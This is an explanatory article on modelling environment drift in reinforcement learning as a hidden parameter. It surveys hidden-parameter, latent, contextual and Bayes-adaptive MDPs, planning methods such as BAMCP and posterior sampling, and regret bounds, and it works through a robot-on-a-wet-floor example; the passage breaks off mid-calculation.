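# Modelling environment drift as a hidden parameter: latent-context and Bayes-adaptive decision processes

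## What does it mean to treat a changing environment as a hidden parameter?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by rewards. Most of the theory assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, but in real environments they often change. The grip of a floor, the traffic on a road and the tastes of a website's visitors can shift after training ends, and usually no sensor detects the shift. One family of methods represents such a shift with a hidden parameter, or latent context, which is a quantity that the agent cannot observe but that determines how the environment behaves. The designer assigns probabilities to the parameter's possible values and to how it changes, and the agent infers the current value from experience while it acts.

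The idea dates from operations research around 1960 and has since reappeared under many names. It may let an agent cope with environments that a worst-case design leaves out, or it may just move the designer's mistakes into the probabilities, depending on what each version of the model assumes.

### The models underneath

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition kernel, a reward function and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The transition kernel, also called the dynamics, gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that the next state will be $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history doesn't improve this prediction. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A designer who knows every component of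 the MDP can, in principle, compute the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

In a robust MDP, the designer does not know the transition kernel, so they choose a set of possible kernels, called an uncertainty set, and look for the policy whose worst result over that set is best. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated this as a game against nature. They also gave a Bayesian treatment, which averages over the possible kernels, and used the best-case and worst-case policies to bound the Bayesian return from above and below. They assumed that the unknown kernel did not change over time. According to *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024), both this work and a 1994 paper by White and Eldeib confined the transition probabilities to a polytope, a region bounded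 by linear inequalities, which the designer had to specify in advance.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state, and since one observation rarely identifies the state, a good policy has to use the whole history. The belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the observations so far, summarises that history. Treating the belief as the state turns the POMDP back into an MDP, but one with a continuum of states, and solving it exactly is feasible only for tiny problems. The models below are all special POMDPs in which the hidden part is small or hardly changes.

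### A robot on a floor

The running example is a robot crossing a floor that is either dry or wet, but the robot cannot see which. At each step it chooses between a fast step and a careful one. A fast step slips with probability 0.1 on a dry floor and 0.5 on a wet one, and it earns 2 if the robot doesn't slip and loses 2 if it does. A careful step earns 0.5 on either floor and gives no information about whether the floor is wet.

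A fast step is therefore worth $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.6$ on average on a dry floor and $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$ on a wet one. A robot that knew which floor it was on would go fast on the dry floor and carefully on the wet one. A robust design whose uncertainty set contains both floors assigns a fast step its worst-case value of 0, so the robot always steps carefully. This guarantees 0.5 a step but gives up 1.1 a step when the floor is dry.

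Now let $b$ be the probability that the robot assigns to "wet". A fast step then has an expected reward of $1.6(1-b)$, which exceeds the 0.5 from a careful step as long as $b$ is below 0.6875. This threshold is right only if the robot is maximizing just its next reward, because it ignores the information that fast steps provide. Careful steps provide none, so a robot that keeps taking them cannot find out that the floor has dried.

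### Where the formal models come from

The oldest of them is the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Richard Bellman had noticed by 1961 that a decision maker who averages over an unknown kernel can turn the problem into an ordinary dynamic program with known rules, provided the state includes a probability distribution over the unknown parameter. Edward Silver developed Bayesian decision rules for such processes in his doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), and Martin turned another thesis on the subject into a book, *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967). The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the model under its present name to Duff's thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002).

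The construction starts from a prior, the probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible kernels before it has any data from the environment it faces. The state of the new problem is the pair $(s,b)$, the ordinary state together with the current belief. If $T(s' \mid s,a;\theta)$ is the kernel under parameter $\theta$, the probability of the next state is the average over the belief, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a recent overview of the field, writes as

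$$P(s' \mid s,b,a) = \int b(\theta)\, T(s' \mid s,a;\theta)\, d\theta .$$

For the robot, this average is $0.1(1-b) + 0.5b$, the chance of a slip on a fast step. Bayes' rule then determines the next belief, so the rules of the enlarged problem are fully known, and its optimal policy accounts for both the reward from a fast step and the information it provides. However, the policy is optimal only with respect to the prior. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) observe in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that it can on average do no better in the real environment than a policy computed from the true kernel, and that it matches that policy in some cases, such as when the prior contains only the true kernel.

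A prior over unrestricted kernels can leave the agent with a lot to learn, because what it learns in one state need not apply to any other. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) reduces how much the agent must learn. Its motivating example is an agent that has swung several bats and picks up a new one. The bats differ in length and weight, and those few numbers determine how every swing goes. In a hidden-parameter MDP, a parameter vector $\theta$ is drawn from a prior $P_\Theta$ at the start of each task. This vector determines the kernel $T(s' \mid s,a;\theta)$ and stays fixed until the next task begins. The paper also assumes that the agent knows when a new task has begun (it can tell that it is holding a new bat) and that the rewards are the same in every task. This is a strong simplification of a general POMDP, because each task is an ordinary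 MDP given $\theta$, and the agent does not have to track changes in $\theta$ during a task.

Later papers usually cite a 2016 version of this work. Its successors first showed, on simple systems with few dimensions, that agents could infer a useful stand-in for the hidden parameters and predict the dynamics at settings they had not met. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) then let the hidden parameters set the rewards too, so that a robot arm might face an unknown payload and an unknown goal at once. The paper also points out that the learned latent variable is only an embedding of the true parameters, and need not equal them or even have the same number of dimensions. A learned "hidden parameter" for the floor might therefore correspond to no physical quantity and still be useful, as long as it separates the cases that call for different behaviour.

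The contextual MDP comes from web advertising. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) considers a site whose visitors differ by age, gender, location and device, with a different MDP describing the behaviour of each type of visitor. A contextual MDP is a function that maps each context to an MDP over shared states and actions. The context may be observable, but the paper concentrates on the case in which it is hidden and takes one of a small, known number of values. It stays fixed for an episode, which is one bounded run of interaction, such as a visit to the site. At the start of each episode the environment picks the context "in a random, adversarial or any other fashion". Hallak and colleagues deliberately assume no distribution over contexts, which separates their model from most related ones and brings it close to the robust MDP. They describe it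 as a robust MDP with an awkward uncertainty set. Tractable robust problems have a "rectangular" set, in which the transition probabilities for each state and action can be chosen separately. The contextual MDP's set is not rectangular, because fixing one transition probability fixes the context and therefore all the others.

*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) assumes a distribution over the hidden environments. In a latent MDP, each episode takes place in one of $M$ MDPs, drawn at the start with fixed mixing weights and not revealed to the agent. The paper lists earlier names for this set-up: hidden-model MDP, multitask reinforcement learning, contextual MDP, multi-modal MDP and concurrent MDP. Two papers that use the term "contextual MDP" may differ on whether the agent sees the context and whether they assume a prior.

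In all of these models, the parameter stays fixed during a task. Choi, Yeung and Zhang had already dropped that restriction at a 1999 workshop, and *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting model, the hidden-mode MDP. It is a finite set of MDPs, called modes, exactly one of which is active at any time. The active mode can change at any step, according to a Markov chain that does not depend on the agent's actions. Their example is a lift (elevator) controller that faces a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet hours. They expect changes to be rare and modes to be few, though the definition requires neither. They also assume that the number of modes is known, a limitation that *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) also notes. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines essentially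 the same object under a new name.

Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, extended this kind of parameter change to continuous parameters. Their dynamic-parameter MDP replaces the independent draws of the hidden-parameter MDP with a transition function $p(z' \mid z)$ from one episode's parameter $z$ to the next. They remark that if the sky is clear now, it is unlikely to be raining a moment later, and a model with independent draws cannot use that knowledge. The parameter still stays fixed within each episode. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with a context that changes at every time step.

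| Model | What is hidden | Discrete or continuous | When it may change | Is a prior assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual MDP (latent case) | The context, which selects the MDP | Discrete in the main analysis | Between episodes, in any manner | No |
| Hidden-parameter MDP | A parameter vector that fixes the kernel (later also the rewards) | Continuous | Between tasks, by independent draws, with the agent aware of each change | Yes |
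| Latent MDP | Which of $M$ MDPs is active | Discrete | Between episodes, by independent draws | Yes, as mixing weights |
| Hidden-mode MDP | The mode, which fixes kernel and rewards | Discrete | At any step, by a Markov chain | Yes, over the first mode and the switches |
| Dynamic-parameter MDP | A parameter vector that fixes kernel and rewards | Continuous | Between episodes, each value depending on the last | Yes, over the first value and the shifts |
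| Bayes-adaptive MDP | The kernel, or the parameters that determine it | Either | Never, in the standard form | Yes |

The first five rows describe environments, but the last row, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, describes the planning problem an agent faces when it holds a prior over environments and takes its own future learning into account. People build it on top of hidden-parameter MDPs or latent MDPs.

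The column on priors also combines two different things. The mixing weights of a latent MDP are the actual frequencies with which each MDP is drawn, and the agent may have to estimate them. The prior in a Bayes-adaptive MDP is the agent's initial belief, which matches those frequencies only if whoever chose the prior got them right.

### How a changing kernel becomes a fixed one

Suppose that the floor is dry in the morning and that rain comes in at noon. Described by the robot's observed state alone, the dynamics need a time index: the kernel $P_t(s' \mid s,a)$ has a slip probability of 0.1 before noon and 0.5 after it, and the morning's experience misleads the robot in the afternoon. Now suppose that the kernel at every moment belongs to a family indexed by $\theta$, so that $P_t(s' \mid s,a) = T(s' \mid s,a;\theta_t)$, and that $\theta$ moves according to a drift law $D(\theta' \mid \theta)$.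 The pair $(s,\theta)$ then has the kernel

$$K(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a) = T(s' \mid s,a;\theta)\, D(\theta' \mid \theta),$$

and no $t$ appears on the right-hand side. The floor still changes, but it now changes as the robot's position does, as one more part of the state that moves under constant rules.

Suppose the floor switches between dry and wet from one step to the next with probability $q$. A fast step from a dry floor then leads to a slip and a dry floor with probability $0.1(1-q)$, and to a slip and a wet floor with probability $0.1q$. It leads to no slip and a dry floor with probability $0.9(1-q)$, and to no slip and a wet floor with probability $0.9q$. These four probabilities do not depend on the time of day.

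Choi and colleagues perform this multiplication for their modes and count how many parameters the structure saves. With $N$ states, $M$ modes and $K$ actions, a hidden-mode MDP has $N^2MK + M^2$ transition parameters, while the equivalent unstructured POMDP has $M^2N^2K$. One of their test problems, a pair of traffic lights on a blocked road, has 8 states, 3 modes and 2 actions, so the hidden-mode MDP needs 393 parameters where the POMDP needs 1,152.

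Any sequence of kernels can be written as one fixed kernel on an enlarged state by setting $\theta_t = t$. This doesn't help a learner, because each value of $\theta$ occurs only once and nothing connects it with the next. Choi and colleagues call reinforcement learning in a changing environment "an impossible task" if the changes have no regularity. The hidden parameter therefore helps only through the regularity that the designer builds into $T$ and $D$, which amounts to several separate assumptions.

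The family has to contain every kernel that the environment will take on. The parameter also has to include everything about the past that helps predict its own future. If a mopped floor dries in about ten minutes, "wet" is not enough, because a floor mopped nine minutes ago will dry sooner than one mopped just now. The survey of multi-agent learning describes Hadoux and colleagues' fix for such cases, in which each mode lasts for a randomly drawn duration.

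The drift law $D$ must stay constant. If floors get wet more often in winter, then $D$ depends on the season, so the season must be added to $\theta$ and must change according to a constant law. Each such fix assumes a constant law one level further up.

Most of this work also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the drift. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) calls this passive non-stationarity and finds that earlier methods concentrate on it. A robot that tracks water in on its wheels violates the assumption. Choi and colleagues mention an easy formal fix, which is to let $D$ depend on the action so that an MDP governs the modes instead of a Markov chain, but this gives the designer more to specify or learn.

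Finally, the robot does not see $\theta$. Xie and colleagues note that if the parameters were known, the enlarged state would give an ordinary MDP, to which standard algorithms apply. Because the parameters are hidden, the result is a POMDP with a fixed kernel. To recover a state the robot can observe, we have to replace $\theta$ with a belief about $\theta$. Computing that belief by Bayes' rule requires a prior, the family $T$, and the drift law $D$.

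### Three ways to be wrong

Any of those ingredients may fail to match the environment the agent meets. Every such mismatch is called misspecification, but there are different kinds, which the floor example helps distinguish.

The robot's prior may include the right environments but give them the wrong probabilities. If the floor is wet one day in ten and the prior puts 0.9 on wet, the true floor still has positive probability, so it is in the support of the prior. (With a continuous parameter, no single value has positive probability, so every neighbourhood of the truth must have positive probability instead.) When the prior gives the truth itself positive probability, this is called realizability, or a grain of truth. Data can then correct the prior, but only if the agent collects them. Since 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.6875, a robot that looks one step ahead will take careful steps,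 learn nothing from them, and keep its error on dry days indefinitely.

A model can list every possible floor correctly and still have the wrong drift law, and therefore assign the wrong probabilities to paths. Suppose the floor changes about once every 20 steps, but the robot's model has $q = 0.001$. For a path of 100 transitions with five changes, this model's probability is about 2.6 million times smaller than that of a model with $q = 0.05$, though still above zero. With $q = 0$, which a hidden-parameter MDP assumes within a task, any path with a change has probability exactly zero. Such a path is outside the model's support even though both floors are in it. So when the environment can change, coverage, the set of environments or paths for which a method's guarantee holds, has to be stated for whole paths.

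The true environment may also be missing from the model. Someone spills oil, and fast steps now slip with probability 0.8, which makes them worth $-1.2$. Under any belief over "dry" and "wet", the predicted probability of a slip is at most 0.5 and the expected value of a fast step is at least 0. More evidence does not help, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the floors already in the model. The model's structure may be wrong too. If the floor is wet only by the door, no single parameter value for the whole room describes it well. The robust design has the same limitation, since an uncertainty set that holds only the dry and the wet floor gives no guarantee on the oily one.

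## How does an agent infer a fixed hidden parameter and plan with it?

In the simplest case, the parameter stays fixed while the agent acts. The robot knows that the floor is either dry or wet, how often a fast step slips on each, and that the floor will not change during its trip. It has to work out which floor it is on and decide how much reward to give up to find out.

### The belief as part of the state

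When an agent with belief $b(\theta)$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, Bayes' rule gives the next belief:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\, T(s' \mid s,a;\theta)}{\int b(\vartheta)\, T(s' \mid s,a;\vartheta)\, d\vartheta} .$$

Each candidate value of $\theta$ gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the transition. The denominator is the belief-averaged kernel $P(s' \mid s,b,a)$ of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. If the rewards also depend on $\theta$, the numerator includes the probability of the observed reward as another factor. Kwon and colleagues use this version for latent MDPs, with a sum over the $M$ MDPs instead of the integral.

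The pair $(s,b)$, the state of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, is often called a hyperstate. Its optimal value satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the next reward and the discounted value of whatever comes after. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, write it in essentially this form:

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\,\bigl[\, R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s',b') \,\bigr].$$

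Here $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $b'$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives for that particular $s'$. A policy that attains the maximum everywhere is Bayes-optimal. In the original MDP, this policy adapts to the whole history, but *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) points out that it needs only the current hyperstate. If the task has a last step, backward induction can therefore find the policy by solving that step first, where only the immediate reward counts, and working back from there.

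### Two steps on the floor

Suppose the robot has two steps left, does not discount future rewards, and starts with $P(\text{dry}) = 0.3$. Its probability of "wet" is 0.7, just above the one-step threshold of 0.6875, so a fast step has a slightly lower expected immediate reward than a careful one ($0.3 \times 1.6 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.48$ against 0.5).

A fast step slips with probability $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.38$. The table gives the belief after each possible first step and the best second step under that belief.

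| First step | Outcome | Probability | $P(\text{dry})$ afterwards | $P(\text{wet})$ afterwards | Best second step | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | No slip | 0.62 | $0.27/0.62 = 0.435$ | 0.565 | Fast | $1.6 \times 0.435 = 0.697$ |
| Fast | Slip | 0.38 | $0.03/0.38 = 0.079$ | 0.921 | Careful | 0.5 |
| Careful | No evidence | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Careful | 0.5 |

Going fast first is therefore worth

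$$0.48 + 0.62 \times 0.697 + 0.38 \times 0.5 = 1.102,$$

while two careful steps are worth 1.0. The robot gives up 0.02 on the first step and gains 0.122 on the second.

The gain comes from the robot's freedom to respond differently to the two outcomes. On average, the belief does not change, since the two possible values of $P(\text{dry})$ average back to the prior, $0.62 \times 0.435 + 0.38 \times 0.079 = 0.3$. The Bellman equation has no separate reward for information, which counts only through $V^*(s',b')$, and so only when it might change a later action.

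Exploration stops being worthwhile when the prior is pessimistic enough. At $P(\text{dry}) = 0.2$, even a fast step without a slip raises the probability only to 0.310, and a second fast step would then be worth 0.497, still less than 0.5. No outcome of the test could change what the robot does next, so the test has no value and the robot steps carefully twice. With two steps left, the test is worthwhile only if $P(\text{dry})$ is above about 0.264. With three steps left, the threshold drops to about 0.227 because the robot has more time to use what it learns.

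The 1.102 is an average over the prior. On a dry floor the same plan earns $1.6 + 0.9 \times 1.6 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 3.09$ on average. On a wet floor it earns $0 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, a quarter of what two careful steps would have earned. Weighting these by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 1.102. Bayes-optimality therefore doesn't guarantee good performance in any single environment, and the Bayes-optimal plan here does badly on the floor that the robot considers more likely. The robust design guarantees 1.0 on both floors.

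A robot that knew which floor it was on would average 1.66 over the same prior. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a racing driver has to drive and brake a few times to find out how slippery the track is, and this testing slows the first laps. A Bayes-optimal agent does not always learn the true value of the hidden parameter. If a robot that discounts future rewards slips several times early on while walking on a dry floor, it may correctly calculate that the expected benefit of further tests does not justify the risk. It then steps carefully forever, and its belief stops changing.

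### Why exact planning is out of reach

The two-step problem fits in a small table, but the table grows quickly with more steps. Each step of the floor problem has three possible results (a careful step, a fast step with a slip and a fast step without one), so 20 steps allow about 3.5 billion histories. In this unusually easy case, with two known floors, many histories lead to the same belief, because only the numbers of slips and clean fast steps matter, and there are just 231 combinations of those numbers.

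With an unrestricted kernel, the agent has to keep a count for every combination of state, action and next state. A Dirichlet prior, which is a common choice, lets the agent update its belief by adding one to a count, but it doesn't reduce the number of beliefs the planner must consider. A small example in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has $4^n$ reachable hyperstates at depth $n$, or about a trillion after 20 steps.

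Planning can also be hard in the worst case when there are few environments. Exact planning in a latent MDP is PSPACE-hard even when the agent knows all $M$ MDPs. PSPACE problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but, as far as anyone knows, may take exponential time. Finding the best policy that ignores history is also NP-hard, though Kwon and colleagues note that this policy earns at least $1/M$ of the optimum. They also mention point-based value iteration, which plans on a grid of beliefs. With grid spacing $\epsilon_d$, it loses at most $\epsilon_d H^2$ reward over an episode of $H$ steps, but its running time grows like $(1/\epsilon_d)^{O(M)}$, so it suits problems with few contexts.

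Holding the belief fixed while planning takes less computation. *EUBRL* (2025) describes this shortcut, called the mean MDP. The agent averages the kernels under its current belief, solves the result as an ordinary MDP, acts, updates the belief and repeats. In the floor example, this amounts to looking one step ahead, so at $P(\text{dry}) = 0.3$ the robot always steps carefully and never learns whether the floor is dry.

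Designers often fix this by adding a bonus for exploring. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) studies bonuses equal to the information a transition gives about $\theta$, and proves that they fade to zero as the agent becomes certain. A bonus for prediction error may not fade, because a noisy transition stays hard to predict however well the agent knows the environment. But an information bonus still rewards knowledge the agent cannot use. With two steps left and $P(\text{dry}) = 0.2$, a large enough bonus would make the robot cross the floor fast to get a result that could not affect its next step.

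Another option is to merge similar beliefs. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) defines the information horizon as the number of steps needed to resolve all uncertainty about the environment. Merging beliefs leaves fewer hyperstates and may shorten this horizon, but it introduces an error in the computed values that grows as the merging becomes coarser.

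### Searching through sampled environments

Guez and colleagues' algorithm, Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), keeps the full Bayes-adaptive problem but examines only a sample of its futures. Before each real step, it runs many simulated episodes from the current situation. Each simulation draws one kernel from the current belief and uses it to the end. In the part of the tree that earlier simulations have explored, it picks the action that maximises

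$$Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}} ,$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $Q(h,a)$ is the average return of earlier simulations that took $a$ there, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has seldom tried. Once the simulation leaves the explored part, a simple default policy finishes the episode, and the return updates the averages along the path. When the planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

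The simulations account for learning without applying Bayes' rule. If 1,000 simulations begin with a fast step from $P(\text{dry}) = 0.3$, about 300 use the dry kernel and 700 the wet one. About 270 of the dry simulations and 350 of the wet ones avoid a slip, so the dry share of the "no slip" branch is $270/620 = 0.435$, which is the posterior in the table above. Guez and colleagues prove that the sampled kernels at every node follow the posterior at that node, so the search needs to be given the posterior only at its starting point. Drawing only the parts of the kernel that a simulation uses also speeds up the search, by a factor of 35 in their maze test.

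BAMCP approximates the average over futures with a finite sample and cuts the search off where discounting makes the remaining reward negligible. As the number of simulations grows, its values converge to the Bayes-optimal ones, up to the error from that cut-off. The theorem gives no bound for a finite planning time, and this kind of search can favour a worse policy for a long time when the best one starts with low rewards. Convergence is also slow when two actions are nearly tied. In one test, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and an uncertain one whose estimated mean is $17/36$, about 0.47. The uncertain one is better once the value of learning is included, but only by about 0.004 in a total of 10, so choosing wrongly loses little reward.

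BAMCP's results were strongest on the problems where exploration was hardest. In a maze with 264 states and three flags to collect, it earned 965 on average over 20,000 steps, with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step. The best competitor run under the same limit earned 671. An older Bayesian method earned 818, but the authors took that result from earlier work, without timings. On a nine-state problem, BAMCP earned 387.6 and the next method earned 386. The authors tuned the competitors separately for each problem and left BAMCP's $c$ unchanged, which makes the comparison more convincing. However, all the standard tests were small grids, mazes and loops.

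Hau and Abate have since extended the method to tasks written in linear temporal logic, such as eventually reaching one place while always avoiding another. They add a small automaton to the hyperstate to track progress on the task, and the search assigns zero to any branch where the automaton shows the task has already failed.

### Acting on a single sample

In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the agent draws one kernel from its belief at the start of each episode, computes the optimal policy for that kernel as though it were the true one, follows that policy for the episode, and updates the belief. The agent therefore solves only one ordinary MDP per episode and doesn't have to plan over beliefs. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, credit the method's use in reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by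 Strens.

The agent explores because its samples vary, and it doesn't calculate the value of a test. On the two-step floor, a robot that draws a fresh sample before each step goes fast at first with probability 0.3. Its expected total is about 1.002, barely better than two careful steps and well short of the Bayes-optimal 1.102. But as long as "dry" keeps some probability, the robot will sooner or later draw it and try a fast step, so it doesn't get stuck for ever in the way a Bayes-optimal robot can.

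Regret measures this performance as the reward the agent loses compared with a policy that knew the true kernel from the start. Bayesian regret averages that loss over environments drawn from the prior. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gave an early bound of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of length $\tau$ and $T$ total steps (this bound and those that follow omit logarithmic factors). Osband and Van Roy then removed a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ for priors that treat the transitions from different states and actions as independent.

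That independence does not hold in a hidden-parameter model. The robot learns about every other tile from one slip on the wet floor, so its prior must link the tiles. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the total loss of posterior sampling over $K$ episodes of length $H$ is at most of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for any prior, however it links the transitions and rewards. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. When the kernel may differ from one step of the episode to the next, no algorithm can guarantee a better rate over all priors. For kernels that are weighted combinations of known components, with $d$ unknown weights, the bound becomes $d\sqrt{H^3K}$. It no longer depends on the number of states $S$, which is the saving a small hidden parameter should bring.

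The proof allows any prior, but it assumes that the true environment is drawn from the prior the agent uses, and that the agent samples exactly from the posterior and plans exactly. It also assumes that the agent faces the same environment in all $K$ episodes. If every trip takes place on a new floor, the robot has to infer and exploit the parameter within a single trip, so a guarantee that the loss vanishes over many episodes is little help.

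### A recent planner with a learned belief

BAMCP and posterior sampling need samples from the belief, which are difficult to draw when the state is, say, a vector of sensor readings. Recent planners replace the exact belief with a neural network's summary of the history. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) infers such a belief during deployment, plans under environments sampled from it, and averages the resulting plans. According to *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026), this approach doesn't update the belief within the plan, so planning ignores the value of the information an action would reveal.

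De Vries and colleagues' planner, by contrast, updates the belief during planning. It runs simulated futures, called particles, in parallel, each with its own state and belief. At every simulated step, each particle chooses an action, samples an outcome and passes that outcome to the network, which returns the next belief. The planner weights the particles by their rewards and predicted future value, then copies the promising ones and drops the others. The resulting choices also serve as training targets for the policy network.

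The method makes more approximations than BAMCP. The network restricts the belief to a simple family of distributions, and the planner corrects the network's errors only one step at a time, treating the previous belief as exact. In the tests, the planner used 8 to 32 particles and looked one to four steps ahead.

The evidence so far is thin. De Vries and colleagues tested two small problems, a grid world and a search for the maximum of an unknown function, with 30 training runs for each setting. More planning helped considerably in the grid world but slightly reduced performance in the function search, where the learning curves soon levelled off and began to decline. The only baseline, a recurrent network trained without planning, failed to learn, which the authors say may be due to poor tuning. The experiments show that more planning can help, but they give little support for the claim that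 the method beats earlier ones.

### When the family itself is unknown

All of these planners need a model of what each value of the hidden parameter would do. A robot that begins with no idea how dry or wet floors behave has to learn both kernels from trips on which nobody tells it the floor. For latent MDPs, Kwon and colleagues proved how expensive this can be. Some families of $M$ MDPs require at least on the order of

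$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{SA}{M}\right)^{M}$$

episodes before any algorithm can find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. The number of contexts is in the exponent. With 15 states and 3 actions, and leaving out the constant and the factor $1/\epsilon^2$, the expression is about 500 for two contexts and 450,000 for seven.

The difficult families work like a combination lock. Only one sequence of $M$ actions earns a reward, and only in one of the contexts. If the agent does not know which context it was in, a failed attempt gives no clue to the right sequence. The transitions are deterministic, so the difficulty does not come from noise in the dynamics. The bound also does not grow exponentially with the length of the episode if the number of contexts stays fixed.

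Revealing the context after each episode removes the exponential cost. The agent still has to act without knowing the context, but afterwards it can assign the data to the right MDP. Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret in this setting is of order $\sqrt{MS^2AHK}$, when the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Zhou, Wang and Du (2023), in *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, improved this to

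$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}^*\, M\,\Gamma\, S A K}$$

plus a term that hardly grows with $K$. Here $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action, and $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is the largest variance in total reward that any deterministic policy produces. The length of the episode now enters only through logarithms. They also proved a lower bound that contains $\sqrt{M}$, so extra contexts always cost something in the worst case, but four times as many contexts only double the regret.

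Without such labels, the agent has to recognise the context from the episode itself. Kwon and colleagues recover the same regret rate if the MDPs are strongly separated, the episodes are long enough, and the agent starts with a fairly accurate model of each MDP. Strong separation means that, for every state and action, the absolute differences between any two MDPs' outcome probabilities sum to at least $\delta$. The floor example is not strongly separated, because the sum is $|0.1-0.5| + |0.9-0.5| = 0.8$ for a fast step but zero for a careful step.

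*Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) uses a weaker assumption in the simpler setting of bandits, which have actions and rewards but no changing state. It assumes that for each pair of contexts, some action has different rewards in the two, though the agent need not know which action. The amount of data needed for learning then falls from exponential to polynomial, provided that the episode is long enough to identify the context. The required length grows with the square of $M$ and shrinks with the square of the separation, and it can still be much smaller than the number of actions.

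The problem itself requires long episodes. Kwon and colleagues' guarantee needs a length that grows like $1/\delta^4$, where $\delta$ measures the difference between the environments. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) proves that, even under strong separation, no algorithm can in general succeed with polynomially many samples unless the episodes are longer than roughly $\log(1/\epsilon)/\delta^2$. Halving $\delta$ therefore roughly quadruples this minimum length.

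The accurate starting model matters in practice too. In simulations with seven random MDPs, Kwon and colleagues' algorithm did as well from a good starting model as with the true labels, but it settled on a wrong model of the contexts and a worse policy when it started from a poor one. Their method for building a starting model from scratch also requires, among other conditions, that short stretches of experience are enough to distinguish the contexts and that a known exploration policy reaches every state. In a test with three MDPs, seven states and two actions, this method still failed when $\delta$ was below 0.2, even with a million short episodes and several thousand longer ones.

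## How is the parameter's change over time modelled?

If the floor can change during the trip, it may have dried since an early slip. Older evidence must therefore count for less than newer evidence, and the drift law $D(\theta' \mid \theta)$ determines how much less.

### Predict, then update

The agent keeps its belief current with a filter that alternates between two steps. Let $b_t$ be the belief after the latest observation. Before it acts again, the agent moves this belief forward with the drift law:

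$$\bar b_{t+1}(\theta') = \int D(\theta' \mid \theta)\, b_t(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

The agent then acts and computes $b_{t+1}$ with the same Bayes update as for a fixed parameter, but starts from the predicted belief $\bar b_{t+1}$ instead of $b_t$. If the drift law leaves $\theta$ unchanged, the two beliefs are equal and this is the ordinary update. With a finite number of contexts, the integral becomes a sum. Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, prove that in this case the agent needs only the current state and the belief over contexts to act optimally. The Bellman equation for a fixed parameter therefore still applies, with the prediction step added to the belief update.

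If a floor switches between dry and wet with probability $q$ per step, the prediction step changes $p = P(\text{dry})$ to $p + q(1-2p)$, which is always closer to 0.5. At $q = 0.02$, the distance from 0.5 shrinks by 4% per step and halves in about 17 steps.

### Two robots on the same floor

Suppose an operator drives the robot for 20 fast steps, starting from $P(\text{dry}) = 0.3$, and the robot slips on only the first two. The robot then takes over and uses the one-step rule, going fast whenever $P(\text{dry})$ is above 0.3125. We can compare a robot whose model has a fixed floor with one whose model gives the floor a 2% chance of switching at each step.

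For the first robot, every clean fast step multiplies the odds of "dry" by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and every slip multiplies them by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. After the drive, the odds are

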